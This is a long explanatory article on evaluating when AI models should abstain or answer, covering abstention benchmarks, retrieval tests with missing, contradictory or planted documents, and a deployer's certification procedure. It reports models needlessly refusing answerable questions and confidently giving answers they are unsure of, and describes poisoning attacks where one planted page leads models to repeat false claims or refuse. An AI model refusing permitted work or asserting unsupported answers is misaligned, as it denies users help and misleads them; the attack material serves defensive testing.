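The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* also reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers too strongly. That fits their finding that abstention fell in another model family after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

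These results are old, as the strongest commercial models in the test were GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 24% figure comes from two open models. Changing o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects. The automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models aren't reliable. Still, the multiple-choice test described earlier, which included Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared.

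### Questions the model can't answer from memory

A question can also have an answer that the model doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 short factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The models get no documents or search tools, and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

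The test's "hallucination rate" differs from selective risk. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined. A model that knows a lot but guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer can therefore have a very high hallucination rate but only moderate selective risk.

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The remaining columns follow from this formula and the published figures. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Those for the last two models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test the company launched in October 2026.

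| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 53% | 41% | 88% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

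The selective risks are slightly too high because the calculation leaves out partially correct answers. Even so, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four older models and probably one of the highest selective risks. It declined most of the questions it didn't know, but it knew so few that more than half of its answers were wrong.

The two newer models did much better, even though the revised test leaves out questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it. The revised test has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Average scores across 86 models were almost identical on the published and secret questions, so there is little sign that models had memorised the published ones.

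Which of the newer models is better depends on the cost of a mistake. At the laptop company's costs of €50 per error and €10 per abstention, 100 such questions would cost about €1,200 with Fable 5.1 and €600 with Gemini 4 Carbon, if partially correct answers count as abstentions. Declining all of them would cost €1,000, so Fable 5.1 would be worse than no system at all, even though it gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon. However, the prompt didn't state these costs, and a threshold outside the model might have removed some of Fable 5.1's errors.

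A very low hallucination rate can also come with many refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the revised test, 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three. The third-highest net score was 46, so Argon can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but it cited the net score, on which Carbon ranked first.

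A newer model may be more or less cautious than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on the original test was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. But in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without documents. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

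These tests measure what a model does when it has to rely on its memory, whereas the laptop system has to decide whether five passages support an answer. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

### Documents that are missing or disagree

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with documents about invented companies, products and people, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The models were instructed to use the documents and to say when they couldn't answer. The Japanese and English versions of the test each have 54 answerable questions and 60 on which the model should abstain. The supporting passages are missing in 54 of those 60, the passages contradict each other in three, and a passage is cut off in the other three.

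Claude Sonnet 4, which had also done best on RefusalBench's single-document questions, noticed every contradiction. Many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the others. But this result comes from only three questions per language, and the English questions are translations of the Japanese ones. With no failures in three independent questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 54% at 90% confidence.

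The same model also refused the most questions that it should have answered:

| Model | Language | Rightly abstained (of 60) | Wrongly abstained (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Japanese | 57 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | Japanese | 54 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | English | 58 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | English | 56 | 5 |

In English, Sonnet 4 correctly declined to answer two more questions than GPT-5, but it also wrongly declined fifteen more. It wrongly declined more than twice as many questions in English as it did when the same questions were in Japanese, so a company that serves employees in several languages should count refusals separately for each language.

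Document formatting also caused refusals. Nearly all the models failed to extract data from a long table when it was split into several passages that arrived out of order. They often abstained even though the passages contained everything they needed. The laptop company could have this problem if its warranty terms are in a long table.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The test also never replaces the true document with a single false one, the condition under which the small models failed in GRAB-RAG.

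### Chatbots that search the web

Commercial chatbots retrieve false documents every day because anyone can publish a web page. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news in August 2024 and again in August 2025. Chatbots gained live web search between the two tests. The Decoder reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from about 18% to 35%.

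Selective risk, the share of answers that are false, rose less than that. It went from about 26% in 2024, when the chatbots answered 69% of the questions, to 35% in 2025, when they answered all of them. As a share of all questions, answers rose by 31 points and false answers by 17, so false answers made up more than half of the net increase.

The audit can't show that web search caused this. The chatbots' underlying models and the news had also changed, and the audit included no comparison with search switched off. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in finding that chatbots choose unreliable sources, although that doesn't make the finding wrong.

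Each chatbot probably received only 30 prompts, for a total of 300, because the published rates, such as 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot and 10% for Claude, are all multiples of one-thirtieth. Claude's 10% would then be three false replies out of 30, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. One of the false claims, that a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, came from a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, and six of the ten chatbots, including Claude, repeated it as fact.

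The results looked better a year later, in August 2026, when NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a report on its experiment with NewsGuard. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot corrected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

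The AI summaries above search results did worse, though they debunked most of the stories overall. Google's summaries usually corrected the false claim, but Bing's usually didn't. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its results also rest on fewer than 15 cases.

NPR also compared these tools with ordinary search. A chatbot or summary failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page supported the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but summaries failed more often. Google objected that many of the replies counted as failures had included useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

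### Debunking isn't abstaining

The two tests don't show that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because they measured different things. The 35% is the share of replies that repeated a false claim, while the three-quarters is the share that corrected one. A reply can do neither, for example by declining to answer, so a chatbot that declined every question would get the best possible score on the first measure and the worst on the second. The tests also used different false stories and products, and the second covered only stories spread by foreign states.

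Debunking is also harder than abstaining. A chatbot can abstain on the monastery question just by recognising that its evidence is weak, but to debunk the claim it needs evidence that Russia shelled the building. The correction helps the user more, because someone who gets only "I don't know" may go on believing that Ukraine did it. For the laptop question, debunking would mean replying that the 90-day page is false and the current policy gives 30 days.

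That is possible only if the system can find the true policy. NewsGuard had fact-checks for the stories in the NPR test, so evidence against them existed, and a chatbot with web search can sometimes find even obscure evidence. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only published correction was in Turkish; a chatbot found the correction and summarised it. Chatbots can also assess the source of a claim. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts.

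The web tests therefore resemble the poisoning experiments in which researchers added many true texts to the collection. They are much less informative for a deployer whose collection has only one page on a subject. Caulfield also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because its second answer is usually better. That makes sense when a second search can find a correction. But in GRAB-RAG, where the prompt contained no true passage, longer reasoning about the same documents helped little on average.

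### A planted page with no competition

To find out what a live product does without contrary evidence, a tester has to plant a claim about something nobody else has written about. A BBC reporter did this in February 2026 with a web page on an obscure subject. Such an experiment is closer to the laptop company's problem than either of the news tests, because no accurate page contradicts the planted one. But one page on one subject is only an example. To estimate how often planted claims succeed, the tester would have to plant many pages on unrelated subjects and record refusals as well as false answers.

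Retesting is difficult because a company can change its product's response to a question once that question has been publicised. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google had also updated some of its replies. Results on the old questions could therefore improve even if new false pages still worked just as well. A tester would need new subjects and new pages each time, and should include ordinary questions to check whether the product has started refusing more of those too.

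### Which findings have been tested on stronger models

Earlier experiments included some commercial models as well. The table lists the strongest models in the tests described so far, though several of these have since been replaced by newer versions:

| Finding | Strongest models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models don't follow a stated confidence threshold | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 | All scored worse than constant refusal at 0.75 and 0.90 |
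| Removing the right option barely raises abstention | Claude Fable 5.1, ChatGPT Astra | Among eight models, abstention rose by 1.5 to 11.1 points |
| One planted page can block an answer | GPT-5.2 | Refused 69–95% of questions under the strongest attack |
| Models repeat planted false answers | GPT-5 mini | Abstained on about 94% of questions; most of its few answers were the planted ones |
| Thresholds fail in a new domain | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | At 10% selective risk, it could answer only 21% of the new questions |
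| False evidence causes far fewer abstentions than missing evidence | Open models with 3.8–8 billion parameters | No comparable test of a frontier model |
| Reversing two contradictory documents changes the answer | Open models with 4–14 billion parameters | No comparable test of a frontier model |
| Unhelpful documents raise confidence | Open models with 7–8 billion parameters | No comparable test of a frontier model |

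Evidence from commercial models best supports the first three findings. GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, so its result may not hold for the full model. The DeepSeek result shows that it may be possible to certify little in a new domain, but it doesn't measure how an old threshold performs on a current frontier model.

The last three findings matter most to a company that relies on its own documents. The laptop company can check them by repeating the earlier document tests on the model it plans to buy. It doesn't need access to the model's internals if it uses the model's stated confidence or the agreement between its sampled answers as the signal.

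## Put the tests together and decide whether to deploy

The laptop company now has a threshold and a separate test for each way its questions or documents might change. To decide whether to launch, it has to run those tests on one unchanged system and compare the results.

### Write down the requirement and freeze the system

Before the first run, the deployer writes down what the system must achieve. She requires a selective risk of at most 10% in every condition, with 95% confidence, and counts an answer as an error if it is false or the documents don't support it. She also requires coverage of at least 40% on clean questions, so the system can't pass by refusing everything. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, recommends setting the pass mark before testing so nobody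 can move it after seeing the results, but allows later changes if the tester documents the evidence for them.

She then freezes the model, prompt, retriever and threshold, and collects 200 fresh questions, since she chose the threshold to suit the old ones. She runs the new questions on four copies of the document collection:

- The clean copy is the collection as it stands.
- The incomplete copy lacks one supporting page for each question.
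- The contradictory copy has an extra page that disagrees with the right answer, such as last year's policy.
- The poisoned copy has a planted page for each question, and the true page stays in place.

The new-domain condition can't use the same questions, so it needs 200 of its own, which she runs on the clean copy.

### Sort every reply into five outcomes

| Outcome | Example for the laptop question |
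|---|---|
| Right answer | "30 days", with the current policy in the collection |
| Planted wrong answer | "90 days" |
| Other wrong answer | "14 days", or an unsupported "30 days" after someone deletes the warranty page |
| Warranted abstention | "I don't know", with no page that settles the question |
| Needless abstention | "I don't know", with the current policy in the collection |

An abstention is judged by what the collection contains, not by what the retriever returned, so if the answer is in the collection and the retriever misses it, abstaining counts against the system. In the contradictory condition, an abstention is needless if a date shows which page is current. The deployer decides whether each question warrants an abstention before the run.

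If a reply reports both figures or never commits to one, she groups it with the abstentions but marks it so that she can count such replies separately. She also marks any abstention that repeats the planted figure. She saves the answer withheld in each abstention, because even a needless abstention may have blocked a wrong answer.

An automatic grader can make these counts wrong. In *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (2025), Booth, Grayson and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tested a chatbot that searches the institute's own publications. They used about 100 questions, and the grader frequently gave empty responses a score of 0.2. Its scores correlated fairly well with human ones (0.79), but they compared only a very small subset, and they concluded that the grader couldn't replace human assessment. Errors in the answer key especially distort tests of confidence. *Comment on NIST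 AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, explains that a system that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers kept only verified tasks from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every system scored better at predicting its own failures.

### How many questions each condition needs

If a system makes no errors in n answers, the binomial bound used to set the threshold puts its error rate at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing an error rate of at most 2% therefore requires about 150 answers with no errors, or 236 answers if one is wrong.

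These are answers, not questions, and they must all come from the same condition. Abstention multiplies the number of questions the deployer has to label:

| Claimed maximum error rate | Answers needed, with no errors | Questions at 80% coverage | Questions at 40% coverage | Questions at 20% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 73 | 145 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 148 | 295 |
| 2% | 149 | 187 | 373 | 745 |
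| 1% | 299 | 374 | 748 | 1,495 |

With 200 questions per condition and coverage of about 43%, the laptop company can test a 10% target and perhaps a 5% one. It couldn't support a 2% claim even if the model made no errors.

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. At the laptop system's coverage, 30–50 prompts yield 13–21 answers. Even if none are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 21% for 13 answers and 13% for 21. That is enough answers to find obvious faults, but too few to certify an error rate. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 stated in the guidelines. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63%.

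The Princeton researchers run each task five times, which shows whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. But five runs of 200 questions still test only 200 questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of a statistical guide, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population has wider confidence intervals, because a different sample of questions could have given a different result. A deployer needs to know that accuracy, since employees will ask questions she hasn't tested.

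If she will launch only when all five tests pass, she can run each at 95% confidence without correcting for the number of tests. A system that is bad in one condition would have to pass that condition's test by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If she plans to launch for whichever conditions pass, she has five chances to approve a bad one, so she should test each condition at 99% confidence. For a 10% target, that takes 44 error-free answers per condition, as it did for the five groups of questions earlier.

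### A pooled pass that hides a failure

Here are invented results for the laptop system, with 200 questions in each condition:

| Condition | Right | Planted wrong | Other wrong | Warranted abstention | Needless abstention | Coverage | Selective risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85 | – | 3 | 8 | 104 | 44% | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| New domain | 60 | – | 2 | 18 | 120 | 31% | 3.2% | 9.8% |
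| Incomplete | 36 | – | 2 | 118 | 44 | 19% | 5.3% | 15.7% |
| Contradictory | 68 | – | 2 | 49 | 81 | 35% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| Poisoned | 38 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 142 | 25% | 24.0% | 36% |
| All together | 287 | 11 | 10 | 201 | 491 | 30.8% | 6.8% | 9.7% |

The pooled result passes, with 21 errors in 308 answers and an upper bound below 10%. That bound is too low, because it is calculated as if the answers were independent, and four of the conditions share the same questions. In the poisoned condition, however, 12 of the 50 answers are wrong. If the true error rate there were 10%, 12 or more errors would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

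The pooled figure depends on how many questions the tester asked in each condition, as it did with the company's departments. It also gives less weight to conditions in which the system often abstains. Poisoned questions make up a fifth of the total but account for only 50 of the 308 answers.

The incomplete condition neither passes nor clearly fails. Its observed error rate is 5.3%, but 38 answers are too few to rule out a rate above 10%. A run with 116 answers could include six errors and still pass, and getting that many answers at 19% coverage takes about 610 questions. She should start the count again with a new batch whose size is fixed in advance, because adding questions until the bound passes would weaken the guarantee. The abstentions are reassuring, since the system answered only two of the 120 questions whose answers were missing from the collection after the pages were deleted.

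Comparing the clean and poisoned rows shows harm that selective risk doesn't measure. Right answers fell from 85 to 38. The system gave 11 planted answers, but needless abstentions rose by 38, so the attack's main effect was to stop employees from getting an answer.

### How often each condition occurs

The deployer can't launch this system under the requirement she wrote down. A manager might object that few questions will involve a planted page, and that the company should weight each condition by how often it occurs. Weighting the conditions this way changes the result a great deal. The table starts with an ordinary month in which 80% of questions are clean, 10% come from a new domain, 5% have incomplete evidence and 5% have contradictory evidence, then replaces a share of those questions with poisoned ones. An abstention still costs €10 and an error €50, but in the last column a planted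 answer costs €500.

| Questions that attackers reach | Selective risk | Cost per 1,000 questions | Cost if a planted answer costs €500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | €6,600 | €6,600 |
| 5% | 4.1% | €6,795 | €8,033 |
| 50% | 11.2% | €8,550 | €20,925 |

Sending all 1,000 questions to staff would cost €10,000. If every error costs €50, the system saves money until attackers reach 87% of questions. If a planted answer costs €500, the system stops saving money at 12%. The €500 figure may be closer to the truth, because an attacker can pick the questions where mistakes cost the most.

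The company can estimate some of these frequencies from past logs. It can count last year's questions by department, check a sample of retrieved passages for missing evidence, and search the collection for old versions of policies. These figures are a reasonable start, though a reorganisation could make them out of date.

Logs can't be used to estimate how often poisoning will happen. A log from before the launch contains no attacks on the system, because it didn't exist yet and nobody had a reason to plant a page for it. A later log may undercount attacks, because a successful one looks like an ordinary confident answer. The frequency also depends on the attacker's choices. One planted page can raise the share of poisoned questions on a topic from zero to 100% overnight.

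The deployer can instead work backwards to a limit, such as the 12% figure, and ask whether the company could keep attackers below it. Averaging makes little sense for topics where one false answer would do serious harm. IMDA recommends "hard-gates" for outputs linked to severe or irreversible harm, where even infrequent failures are unacceptable. The company could, for example, set one for questions about safety recalls and investigate any planted answer that gets through.

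### What to do after a failure

A stricter threshold helps only if the planted answers have lower confidence than the right ones, which the deployer can check in the saved scores. If the planted answers score as high or higher, the deployer has several other options.

She can narrow the questions the system may answer. Perhaps nine of the 11 planted answers were on topics with only one genuine page. Sending questions on those topics straight to staff would remove most of the errors, along with some right answers. But she can't claim the lower error rate from the same run, because she picked the topics after seeing where the errors were. She needs to test the narrower system on new questions, including some just outside the permitted topics. IMDA gives the example of a flight-booking app that is asked for a hotel.

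Restricting the sources addresses poisoning earlier. Booth and colleagues' chatbot searches only NIST publications, and only trusted users on the internal network can reach it. They name data poisoning as a threat but report no test of it, so their protection depends on limiting who can add documents and who can ask questions. The laptop company could do the equivalent by having its system check an approved list before it indexes a page. The company would then have to rerun the clean and incomplete conditions, because a stricter list may exclude the only page that answers a question.

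Passing more questions to staff works only if there are enough staff and they have better evidence than the system. In the ordinary month, they already receive 590 of every 1,000 questions. If they look up the return period in the same poisoned collection, they may repeat "90 days", so they need to ask the policy's owner or check the original document.

The company can also decide not to deploy. To judge whether that is too cautious, it needs to know how well its current process works. IMDA suggests human performance as one basis for a pass mark, so the company could give staff the same clean and contradictory questions. If staff cite an outdated policy in 15% of their answers, a system with a 3% error rate on those questions may be worth using on documents that outsiders can't change. If staff are nearly always right, there is less reason to accept the risk.

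### Monitor answers and abstentions after launch

Every month, the company should label a random sample of released answers and another of withheld ones. Suppose the system withholds 590 answers in a month and staff check 100 of them at random. If 45 of the 100 were right, the system withheld an estimated 266 right answers that month. The 95% margin is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the real number is probably between 208 and 323. That result justifies looking for a more lenient threshold, but the company has to certify the new threshold on separate questions.

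Reading the questions the model declined to answer also reveals missing documents. *School Vouchers Bot* (2025) reports that the questions The Texas Tribune's chatbot couldn't answer gave the news organisation insight into readers' unmet needs. The laptop company might find that its model declined fifty questions about parental leave because nobody had uploaded the leave policy.

Some events should trigger a new calibration straight away, without waiting for the monthly sample:

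- The company changes the model, prompt, retriever or reranker.
- It imports, deletes or rewrites a large number of documents.
- A new department or subject makes up a noticeable share of the questions.
- The alarm on released answers goes off, or labelled samples show a selective risk above the target.

If abstentions suddenly rise on one subject, the company should investigate before it calibrates the threshold. If the cause is a planted or missing page, it should repair the collection first, or it will fit the threshold to a damaged collection.

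IMDA recommends a smaller set of tests for scheduled reviews and a repeat of the same benchmarks after significant changes. It counts changes to the model, system prompt and architecture as significant, but mentions the documents only under scheduled reviews. Repeating the old tests is a good way to check whether an update made something worse. A small subset can't renew the certificate, though, because the model would answer only about 13 of 30 questions.

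### What official guidance asks for

IMDA comes closest to the procedure described here. It recommends pass marks, out-of-domain questions, and separate tests of retrieval and of whether the answer follows from the retrieved text. It also asks testers to break results down by topic instead of relying on a total. For incomplete evidence, it points to KnowOrNot, a government tool that removes pieces of information from a knowledge base one at a time and checks whether the model still tries to answer.

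The main gap in IMDA's guidelines concerns false documents. IMDA tells testers to plant documents that contain hidden instructions and check that the app treats them as data instead of obeying them. But a page that wrongly gives employees 90 days contains no instructions, so an app could treat it as data, answer "90 days" and pass. The app would also pass the grounding test, since the page supports the answer. The guidelines do recommend measuring performance with and without an attack, which would reveal lost answers if the tester also planted false statements. Their tests for inaccuracy don't pair the error rate among answered questions with the share answered, so a system could improve its accuracy by abstaining, and the report wouldn't show why.

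NIST's recent work is more general. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers objected that the draft left out asking a system for its confidence and comparing that with the outcome. Without that step, a tester can't tell whether a confidence threshold would work. The researchers also asked for tests under varied conditions and for reports of the worst results alongside the average. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for building a custom assessment, which suits a company with its own documents. However, the framework applies to AI systems of every kind and was still a draft when comments closed in October.

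Government evaluators from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the European Union, Japan and the United States, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It recommends that testers check automatic scores against human judgements and consider whether they have enough questions. It does not cover adversarial testing, building new tests or interpreting results, all of which a company has to do if it tests a model by planting pages in its own collection.

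Cyber security agencies pay more attention to attackers. According to SecurityBrief UK, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that attacks using planted instructions may not be fully preventable, which is a good reason to limit what a system can read. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI supply chains (ASD, 2025), backed by agencies from Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and other countries, has a section on data poisoning. The key question in that section is about training data, but a false returns policy can enter the laptop company's collection years after the model is trained.
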